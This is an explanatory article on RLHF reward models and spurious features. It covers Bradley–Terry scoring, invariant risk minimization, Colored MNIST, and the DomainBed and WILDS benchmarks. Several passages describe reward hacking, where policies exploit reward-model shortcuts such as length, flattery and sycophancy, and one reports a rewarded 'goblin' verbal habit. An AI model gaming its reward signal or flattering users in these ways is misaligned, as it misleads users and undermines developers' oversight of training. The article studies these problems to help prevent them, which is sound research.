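# Can reward models learn to ignore spurious features that nobody has named?

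## Reward models, spurious features and what it means for one to be unnamed

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that it gives the preferred response the higher score. They then use the scores to train a language model. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is appealing because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

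A reward model learns only from those choices. If the preferred responses in the training data also tend to be longer, or to open with a compliment, then length and compliments help predict the choices, and the model may reward them even when they don't make a response better. The language model being trained then writes longer responses and more compliments. Engineers have known about length for years and can correct for it. It is much less clear whether training can also make a reward model ignore regularities that nobody has listed, and the answer depends on definitions from the study of how models behave on data unlike their training data.

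### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an influential version of the recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the labels are noisy.

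Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, but typically reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. Commercial vendors deliver the data in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks. The chosen response may be incorrect, since it only has to look better than the alternative. When users judge responses to their own prompts, the kind of user is also correlated with the kind of response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also happen to like such answers.

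To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over all pairs,

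−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A pair adds 0.13 to the total if the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences count, adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes no probability, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. The function r is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. That layer can use anything the language model represents about a text, including its tone and formatting.

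The language model that learns from the scores is the policy. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, the core of the quantity to maximize was the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π₀ is the model from which the policy started, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. The penalty is there to limit reward hacking, in which a policy obtains high reward in ways its designers did not want.

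This second stage makes small regularities matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, reports that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that RLHF dramatically amplifies even a slight skew. A reward model that slightly favors length may look good on a fixed set of test pairs, but training a policy to maximize its scores will push the policy toward longer responses.

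### Environments, invariant features and spurious features

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the pairs, whatever their origin, and minimizes the average loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment about photographs to show how this can go wrong. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a classifier can reach a low average error by recognizing grass, and then fail on a cow on a beach.

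Their proposed remedy is to keep the data in separate environments. An environment is a set of data from a single condition, such as one place, one period or one group of raters, and an environment label is the record of which environment an example belongs to. Researchers habitually shuffle their data before training, which destroys the record of which examples came from where. That record could show that the link between cows and grass is stronger in one country than in another.

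Response length can be a spurious feature in preference data, meaning that it predicts the label (here, the rater's choice) in the training data, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. Suppose that in the first week of a contract the longer of two responses is usually more complete, and raters choose it. By the fourth week the developer is sampling from a newer policy that pads its answers, and raters choose the longer response no more than half the time. An invariant feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment considered. Let Y be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let φ be the difference between the two responses in some feature. The feature is invariant if the average of Y, given φ = h, is the same in all the environments for every value h that they share. Arjovsky and colleagues built invariant risk minimization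 (IRM) on this idea. The method searches for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

Length is sometimes relevant to quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the right degree of conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. The words "under consideration" also matter, because a feature's relationship to quality may hold steady through six weekly batches and break down in the seventh, when a policy has learned to produce the feature on demand. Policy training creates a new environment, and nobody has data from it in advance.

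### Named, tracked and untracked features

Engineers can correct for length because it is a named feature. They can balance the dataset so that long and short responses win equally often, or subtract a length penalty from the score. Another method splits the reward model's output into a part for quality and a part for length. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that such corrections require someone to specify the spurious variable first, and that developers can hardly anticipate every pattern a policy might exploit.

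A feature is unnamed if no label, rule, data augmentation or test in the training process refers to it. It may still be detectable through a variable that somebody recorded for other reasons, such as the batch number. If raters in the third batch favored a certain phrase, that phrase would predict choices better in that batch than in the others, and an algorithm could in principle detect the difference without anyone knowing what the phrase was.

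Something like this happens in real data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on many overlapping subsets of two preference datasets and compared how well the models predicted a pair when it was in the training set and when it was not. In one dataset, predictions on unseen pairs were much worse for users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the rest in their command of English or the topics they raised, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models had picked up something in these users' prompts and preferences that has no name but is linked to the recruitment wave.

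OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Staff eventually traced the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality setting. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the signal had scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs to the same problem. Nobody had intended this or tested for it. Staff could identify the cause because the personality setting was logged, and the Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". By then the habit had already spread to responses without the setting, so the log helped staff diagnose the problem but not prevent it.

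The worst case is an unnamed feature that no recorded variable tracks. Suppose two models each write half the responses in every batch, and the stronger one uses more semicolons, but the dataset doesn't record which model wrote each response. Semicolons then predict the raters' choices equally well in every week and for every rater, so no column in the data separates them from quality. The relation breaks only when a policy learns to put semicolons into bad answers.

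### Why a rater bias is not a spurious feature

The features discussed so far go along with people's choices by accident, but some unwanted features cause those choices. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the two as separate problems. The first is that reward models can generalize badly even from correctly labelled data, because many scoring rules fit the same choices. The second is that human approval differs from human benefit, and raters can approve of an answer because it sounds confident or takes their side. A rater bias, in this sense, is a feature that sways raters but that the designers do not want to reward.

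The difference matters because invariance learning can only help with accidents. The table below shows eight invented preference pairs from two weekly batches. For each pair, it records separately whether the rater chose the more accurate response, the more flattering one and the longer one.

| Batch | Pair | Chose the more accurate? | Chose the more flattering? | Chose the longer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
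| Week 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Week 1 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Week 1 | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Week 1 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Week 4 | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Week 4 | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Week 4 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| Week 4 | 8 | no | yes | yes |

Eight pairs are too few to learn from, so each row stands for a thousand like it. In the pooled data, all three features predict the winner equally well: the more accurate response won six times out of eight, and so did the more flattering one and the longer one. A Bradley–Terry model with any one of them as its only feature would add about 1.1 points to the reward for that feature, since σ(1.1) is roughly 0.75. When the model includes all three, ERM still gives length some weight, because the longer response won three of the four pairs where accuracy and flattery favor different responses.

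The batch labels show that the longer response won four out of four comparisons in week 1 and two out of four in week 4. No single bonus for length fits both weeks, which is grounds for an invariance method to discard length. The more accurate response won three out of four in each week, and so did the more flattering one.

A method that looks for the most predictive set of invariant features would keep flattery, and by its own standard it would be right to. Accuracy alone is invariant, with an average loss of 0.56 per pair. Accuracy and flattery together are also invariant, because in both weeks a response that was ahead on both always won, and the raters split evenly when the two conflicted. Using both lowers the best achievable loss to 0.35. The closing dialogue of the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues touches on this point. One character argues that a model trained on human annotations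 imitates the annotator's thinking, and that the relation between input and label is then often stable. The two characters take this as good news for ordinary training, but it also means that a reward model imitates the annotator's weaknesses.

Flattery is rewarded less consistently in real preference data than in the table, where it is rewarded in every environment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that in one of Anthropic's preference datasets, agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared that dataset with two others. The more agreeable response in a pair was preferred more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. When the user had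 made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was +23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another. Treating each dataset as an environment would therefore provide some evidence against relying on agreement, but a developer who uses one pool of raters under one set of instructions may see no such variation.

Much of the literature treats the two problems as one. Yang and colleagues, for instance, define spurious features as ones that do not cause human labels, then list sycophancy beside length as an example, although sycophancy does cause labels when raters reward agreement. The two problems are easy to confuse because "spurious" has several senses. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed how researchers use the word and found four: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalize, is one a human would not use,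 or does harm. A correlation between flattery and high ratings can be harmful and still generalize very well. Removing it requires deciding what raters should reward, and more data of the same kind will not settle that.

### The argument for pessimism

A shortcut is a spurious feature or rater bias that a trained model relies on. The argument against leaving unnamed shortcuts to the training process has three premises and a conclusion.

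1. Invariance methods rarely beat ERM, even when they have environment labels. This is a claim about experiments, and an early one: *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) already noted evidence that ERM remained the state of the art on many problems that require generalization to new distributions.
2. Without environment labels, nothing in the inputs and labels identifies the invariant features. This is a mathematical claim. The invented table gives the flavour of it, since without the batch column accuracy and length have identical records.
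3. Preference data lacks suitable environment labels. Batch numbers and rater identities often exist, so the weight here falls on "suitable": the strength of the shortcut has to differ between the groups that the labels define.
4. Therefore training alone, on prompts, responses and choices, cannot be trusted to remove shortcuts that nobody has named. For rater biases the conclusion does not even need the premises, because an invariance method that worked perfectly would keep any bias that all the raters share.

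## Learning invariance from labelled environments

In the invented table of preference pairs, the batch column was enough to tell length from accuracy. Invariance methods use this kind of comparison to train a model. The idea comes from causal inference and requires an environment label on every example. The methods can fail even with labels, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely when.

### Direct causes

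Air pressure affects the weather and also moves the needle of a barometer. Pushing the needle with a finger breaks the link between needle and weather, but the weather still depends on the pressure in the same way. In general, the way a variable depends on its direct causes changes only when someone interferes with the variable itself.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed using this fact in reverse. Their method, invariant causal prediction, starts with a target, a list of measured variables and data from several environments. For every subset of the variables, the analyst fits a regression of the target on that subset and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. The analyst keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. With tests at the 5% level, the final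 list contains a false cause at most 5% of the time. In gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data. The difference disappeared after adjusting for a second gene, which made the second gene a candidate cause. The analyst doesn't need to know what changed between the environments, which makes the method attractive for unnamed features.

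If preference data come from a single environment, even the empty subset of features passes the test, so the method selects none. A developer can create environments by splitting the data on something that preceded the rater's choice, such as the date, but splitting on a consequence of the choice can destroy the invariance that the method tests for. Giving raters new instructions halfway through a contract intervenes on the label itself, and afterwards even a response's accuracy may no longer relate to their choices in the same way.

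The number of subsets also doubles with every added variable, reaching about a million for 20 variables and a trillion for 40. And a reward model has to learn its features at the same time as it learns how to weigh them, because a text does not come as a list of variables.

### The IRM objective and its penalty

IRM was designed for this harder case. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the aim with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

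Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,  X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on X₁ and X₂ together gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM would rely mostly on X₂, which is the better predictor, and would fail wherever X₂ was no longer correlated with Y. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses the same example to argue that the regression on X₁ alone, which stays the same in both environments, also describes the mechanism that produced Y. Invariant causal prediction cannot handle this case because the errors vary more in the second environment. IRM requires only that the average of Y, given the features, is the same in every environment.

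The full objective is to choose Φ and w so as to

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

Here Φ turns the raw input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, w∘Φ applies Φ and then w, and Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Minimizing the sum alone is ordinary training, and the constraint adds the requirement of invariance. Constant features satisfy the constraint but predict nothing, and minimizing the sum rules them out.

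Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the objective impractical for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

In this version, Φ outputs the prediction and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative measures whether the loss in environment e would fall if all the predictions were scaled up or down slightly. It is zero when the predictions have the best scale for that environment. Squaring the derivative penalises errors of scale in either direction, and λ sets the weight of this penalty, so the method reduces to ERM when λ = 0.

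On the invented preference pairs, a reward model might give the longer response a bonus of 1.1 points and reward nothing else. In week 1 the longer response always wins, so a larger bonus would lower the loss, and the derivative is −0.27. In week 4 the longer response wins half the time, and the derivative is +0.27. The two cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training does not change the bonus. The penalty is λ times the sum of their squares, which is 0.15. A bonus of 1.1 for accuracy has a derivative of zero in both weeks, so it adds no penalty.

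### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a task based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time. They also colored each image red or green to match its label, but how often the color matched varied between environments.

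| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Color agrees with the label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

In the pooled training data, color agrees with the label 85% of the time. When shape and color point to different labels, color matches the label in 65% of cases, so the classifier with the fewest training errors always follows color. That classifier is right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test.

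Among images where shape and color conflict, color predicts the correct label 57% of the time in the first training environment and 75% in the second, so no single classifier that uses color gives the correct probability in both. A classifier that uses only shape is right on 75% of all images in each environment.

The networks' results roughly matched this arithmetic. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A network that saw the images in grayscale, and so could not use color, reached 73.0% at test.

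Problems with choosing IRM's hyperparameters weaken this result as evidence about unnamed features. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original experiment used the test environment to choose them. When they drew hyperparameters at random, IRM still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the IRM run that performed best in the training environments, the model did worse at test than one that always outputs zero.

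The other weakness is that the experimenters set the strength of the shortcut by hand, which they can do only if they have already named it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, constructs its environments the same way. If nobody has named the shortcut, a developer depends on having environments where its strength happens to differ.

### How many environments are enough

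Each additional environment rules out only some of the ways to combine spurious features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which every example has a label, some invariant features and dₑ spurious ones. The features are normally distributed with means that depend on the label, and the means of the spurious features also vary between environments. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the objective rather than sampling noise.

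When the raw input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM recovers the best invariant classifier if the number of environments, E, is greater than dₑ. If E is at most dₑ, the classifier that minimizes the IRM objective relies on spurious features.

Suppose, for example, that the chosen response leads on average by 1 unit in length and 3 in formatting in one batch of preference data, and by 3 in length and 1 in formatting in another, with the same spread in both. Neither feature is invariant on its own, but their sum leads by 4 units in both batches, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. IRM would keep the sum because it satisfies the constraint and lowers the loss. A third batch with leads of 1 and 1 would show that the sum isn't invariant, since it would lead by only 2 units there.

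Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that if the spurious features are informative enough, a classifier that uses only those features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant classifier.

Colored MNIST has one spurious dimension and two training environments, which is enough environments to meet the threshold. Six weekly batches of preference data would be enough for at most five spurious dimensions, and nobody knows how many a reward model has. Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier proved a theorem for the linear case in which the required number of environments grows with the size of the input. They called this result pessimistic and hoped that two environments would often be enough in practice.

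Reward models are far from linear, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. For inputs that are an arbitrary function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features close to the training environments but uses all features everywhere else, exactly as ERM would. Almost all training examples fall in the region where it uses only invariant features, so the IRM penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows. In a sufficiently different environment, almost every example falls outside that region. If the spurious correlations are also reversed there, the predictor is nearly always wrong.

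If the training environments nearly covered the possible ones, they would rule out such a predictor, but then ERM should do about as well as IRM. The theorem proves that the two-mode solution exists but leaves open whether gradient descent would ever find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the theorem relies on environments that barely overlap. The result is still worrying for RLHF because policy training moves the responses away from anything in the preference data.

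Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, obtain a guarantee for non-linear models by assuming more about the data. They assume that hidden variables generate the inputs by the same process in every environment, and that there are no unobserved confounders. Given the label and the environment, the hidden variables must also follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad standard class. Under these assumptions, a model can recover the hidden variables up to simple transformations and then identify the direct causes of the label. A developer would probably struggle to check these assumptions for preference data.

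### When IRM returns the wrong predictor

The penalty form of IRM can also fail for reasons other than too few environments. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for color, and changed how often each agrees with the label so that shape is the better guide in training. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Color agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. Assuming unlimited data, they calculated exact test losses of 0.18 for the predictor that uses only shape, 0.28 for ERM, and 0.38 for the penalty form of IRM with λ taken to infinity. This form of IRM therefore relies on color even more than ERM does.

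This happens because the penalty checks only the overall scale of the predictions. The selected predictor is a little too confident on images where shape and color agree, and not confident enough on images where they conflict. These errors cancel exactly in both training environments, so the penalty is zero. Adding environments doesn't help if color agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each one. The failure was milder in actual neural networks, where IRM and ERM did about equally badly.

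The exact constraint would reject that predictor, but it can lead to a different wrong choice. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments with two features. Each feature alone has an invariant relation to the label, but the two combined do not. IRM keeps whichever has the lower training loss. The first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second gives between about 0.455 and 0.50, depending on how often it is nonzero. If the training environments all come from the low end of that range, IRM keeps the second feature, even though in some other environments it is almost always zero and predicts nothing. Similarly, correct citations might indicate quality wherever they occur, yet be useless for judging responses to prompts where nobody cites anything.

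Finite data causes a further difficulty, since measured frequencies are never exactly equal. When Kamath and colleagues changed the frequencies in three environments by at most half a percentage point, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the strict form of the scale constraint. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists this collapse into invariant but uninformative features as a standard failure of invariance training. A finite λ loosens the constraint, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its value.

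### Identifiable but out of reach

Even when the environments determine which features are invariant, finding those features may take too long. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, considered about the simplest version of the problem: linear regression, two environments, and exact knowledge of all the variances and covariances. The task is to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. Ordinary regression on the same numbers is routine algebra, but they proved that this task is NP-hard, even when the data identify the invariant solution uniquely. A polynomial-time method, meaning one whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, would therefore imply P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

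Gu and colleagues also propose a compromise between ERM and strict invariance. Their estimator adds a penalty for each variable, which grows with how much the predictions can vary between environments when that variable is included. A small penalty gives something close to ERM, and a large one gives the invariant solution, provided that the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. Intermediate penalties are useful because strict invariance can discard useful information. If 95% of cows stand on grass in one country and 70% in another, an invariant classifier ignores the grass, and so loses accuracy in a third country where most cows also stand on grass.

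Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML), show a related limit on learning from samples: under a computational hardness assumption, no polynomial-time method can find the invariant predictor in some problems where exhaustive search can. They start with a problem in which one combination of a few variables, hidden among many, predicts the label. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can find this combination, although exhaustive search could find it from a moderate number of examples. They then add one spurious variable that follows the label with a different strength in each environment. The hidden combination is now the only direction that is both invariant and predictive. Exhaustive search still recovers it, but a polynomial-time method that did so would contradict the assumption.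 The construction needs only two environments.

This hardness result shows only that some hard instances exist if the assumption, which is a strong one, is true. Well-known conjectures about finding hidden structure in random graphs motivate the assumption, but Zhou and colleagues say explicitly that it does not follow from them. The difficulty also comes from searching for the predictive combination, which would be just as hard to find without a spurious variable beside it. They list several conditions under which fast methods work, for example when the correlations of spurious features with the label visibly change between environments and those of invariant features don't. In their simulations, which had four invariant features among 20, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

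### Why a few different environments beat many similar ones

The other half of the paper by Zhou and colleagues is more useful to someone who is collecting data. They measure how much the environments differ with a parameter γ. Hold the invariant features fixed, and compare the average value of each spurious feature across the environments. Roughly speaking, γ is the largest gap. In their linear model, if the spurious features follow the label in the same way in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the invariant features. Otherwise the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

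k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the total number of feature dimensions, k the number of invariant ones and |E| the number of environments.

The evidence against a spurious feature is a gap of size γ between averages. Because of sampling error, an average over n examples is uncertain by about 1/√n, so the gap stands out only when n is well above 1/γ². Environments that differ half as much therefore require four times as many examples.

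Multiplying the formula by |E| gives the total amount of data needed, which doesn't depend on the number of environments. With one spurious dimension, two environments with γ = 0.6 need a ninth as many examples in total as twelve environments with γ = 0.2. With more spurious dimensions, the differences between environments also have to cover all of them. For example, batches that differ only in the effect of length don't help a model learn to ignore semicolons. Zhou and colleagues' condition for covering every spurious dimension requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for IRM.

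In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also varied the color correlations in Colored MNIST and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. With γ = 0, ERM scored 54% and IRM 61%. With γ = 0.8, they scored 76% and 84%. Raising γ therefore added 22 to 23 percentage points, compared with 7 to 8 from switching from ERM to IRM. Identical environments contain nothing for an invariance method to exploit, so IRM's lead at γ = 0 presumably has some other cause.

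Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring how diverse the environments are before concluding that the algorithm is at fault. A developer would train a model with ERM, compute how much each internal feature's correlation with the label varies across environments, and take the median. If the median is small, adding different environments would help more than adding examples from similar ones. A developer could run the same check on a reward model, using batches or groups of raters as environments, without naming any feature. One unstable shortcut among thousands of stable features would barely change the median, though, so the features whose correlations vary most are worth checking separately.

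## How plain training compared on DomainBed and WILDS

Around 2020, two teams compared ERM with invariance methods on much larger and more varied data than Colored MNIST. Their results are the main evidence for the pessimistic argument's first premise, that invariance methods rarely beat ERM. Both teams gave every method they compared with ERM an environment label for each training example, so they studied an easier problem than learning to ignore unnamed features without suitable labels.

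### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for generalizing to new environments, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a testbed called DomainBed to compare these methods under equal conditions. The preprint covers nine algorithms and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets are artificial: Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST whose environments differ in the angle of the digits. The other five contain real pictures. One of these, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one environment, measured accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for each environment.

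Two of ERM's rivals, besides IRM, come up again below. CORAL (short for correlation alignment) adds a penalty when a network's internal features have different averages or covariances in different environments. Unlike IRM, it ignores how the features relate to the label. If accurate answers were more common in one batch of preference data than in another, CORAL would penalize a feature that measured accuracy, even though the feature was invariant. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps the ordinary loss but gives more weight to whichever environment currently has the highest loss. In the notation used for IRM, it aims to

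minimize over models f: maxₑ Rᵉ(f),

where ERM would minimize the average.

For each algorithm and hidden environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They ran the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 candidates, a step called model selection. Pooled validation picks the network with the best accuracy on held-back examples from the training environments. Leave-one-out validation retrains without one training environment, tests on that environment, repeats this for each training environment, and averages the results. Test-environment validation uses held-back examples from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

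| Rule for choosing settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best rival, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-out validation | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-environment validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

MMD is similar to CORAL but compares the feature distributions with a different measure. Under every rule, the best method beat ERM's average by less than one point. Most of IRM's deficit under pooled validation came from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

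For the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) enlarged the study to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks. With pooled validation, ERM now averaged 66.6%, CORAL 67.5% and IRM 65.4%. With leave-one-out validation, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%. This 1.8-point lead is an exception to their repeated claim that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any validation rule. They also found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, though with three repetitions they could have detected only a fairly large one. They advised practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

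ERM also did well against the results other researchers had published for their own methods. In the preprint, it beat the best published result on all four datasets where a comparison was possible. By the conference version, a newer method had scored higher on PACS (87.8% against 85.5%), and ERM's average lead over the best published results had shrunk to 0.3 points. Much of ERM's strength came from using a larger network, because replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM under pooled validation.

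Many of the rival methods become ERM at some setting, as IRM does when its penalty weight is zero. Such a method should never do much worse than ERM if its settings are well chosen. When it does worse, either the search didn't try good settings or the selection rule didn't pick them.

### Model selection on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the one DomainBed dataset where both the shortcut (color) and the invariant feature (the digit's shape) are known. IRM appeared to give no benefit there with pooled validation, but with test-environment validation it beat ERM by almost twelve points and came close to the 75% accuracy that shape alone allows. The candidates came from the same kind of random search in both cases, so IRM could produce networks that mostly ignored color, but pooled validation failed to select them.

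The percentages in the task's design explain why. When the hidden environment is the one with mostly reversed colors, a network that follows color scores about 85% on the validation examples, and one that follows shape scores about 75%. Selecting on pooled validation accuracy therefore favors color by ten points, however well IRM has worked, and the chosen network gets only about 10% right at test. When either of the other two environments is hidden, color is nearly uninformative in the pooled training data, because it mostly matches the label in one training environment and mostly doesn't in the other. Ordinary training then learns shape and scores about 75%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53%, close to what all nine methods scored.

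Leave-one-out validation did much worse on Colored MNIST, even though it rewards networks that cope with a new environment. With one of the three environments hidden for testing and another left out for validation, only one remains for training, so an invariance method has no second environment to compare it with. A network trained on an environment where color agrees 90% of the time learns color, and then scores about 10% on one where the colors are reversed. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule favors settings under which training fails. If training fails for two of the three hidden environments and the network follows color in the third, the average is 36.7%, exactly ERM's score in the conference version.

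Test-environment validation succeeds because it brings in information about the new environment. A choice among 20 candidates carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, yet for IRM it made the difference between 52% and 70%. Developers lack this information when a shortcut has no name. A developer who knows that color is the problem can build a validation set where color is uninformative, or remove the color. Otherwise, the developer needs data from an environment where the shortcut happens to fail. For a reward model, this could be a set of carefully checked comparisons between responses from a later policy, and the checkers would not have to know which shortcut the policy was exploiting.

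Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Every rule depends on an assumption about how the test data will relate to the training data, and nobody can check that assumption in advance. Pooled validation assumes the two are similar, while leave-one-out validation assumes the training and test environments are random draws from the same population.

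Across DomainBed, pooled validation gave better results than leave-one-out validation, but this finding is disputed. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) proved a bound on the average error in new environments that includes a term for how flexible the model is relative to the number of training environments. With few environments, a flexible model can overfit to the environments themselves, even if it has plenty of examples from each. Held-back examples from the same environments don't reveal this. Li and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary training with stronger regularization, which keeps the model simpler, and choosing the strength on held-out environments. They tested this with linear models on fixed image features, where they could control flexibility precisely, and found that held-out environments were better for choosing the strength than held-back examples. Their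 results may differ from DomainBed's partly because leave-one-out validation works poorly when it leaves only one or two environments for training.

Knowledge of the test data can also affect results before researchers apply any rule. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that even under DomainBed's standard protocol, information can leak through the hyperparameter search space. If researchers choose the range of penalty weights after seeing what works on a benchmark, a published result partly reflects that experience. A developer facing a new shortcut would have no such experience.

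### WILDS

DomainBed's environments are somewhat contrived, since, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark, anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would just label a few cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with changes of environment that users of machine learning actually face. In one, a model learns to recognize tumors in tissue from some hospitals and is tested on tissue from another, where technicians stain it differently. Others test the model on data from new camera traps, laboratory batches or countries. *WILDS* includes only datasets on which ERM lost a good deal of accuracy, and leaves out several realistic shifts that did little harm.

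A model may score lower in a new environment only because that environment is harder. Wheat heads, for instance, are harder to count where farmers plant wheat more densely. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues accounted for this by training a second model on a mixture that included the test environments and comparing it with the ordinary ERM model on the same test data. On satellite images, the model trained on the mixture classified land use correctly 48.6% of the time in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary model.

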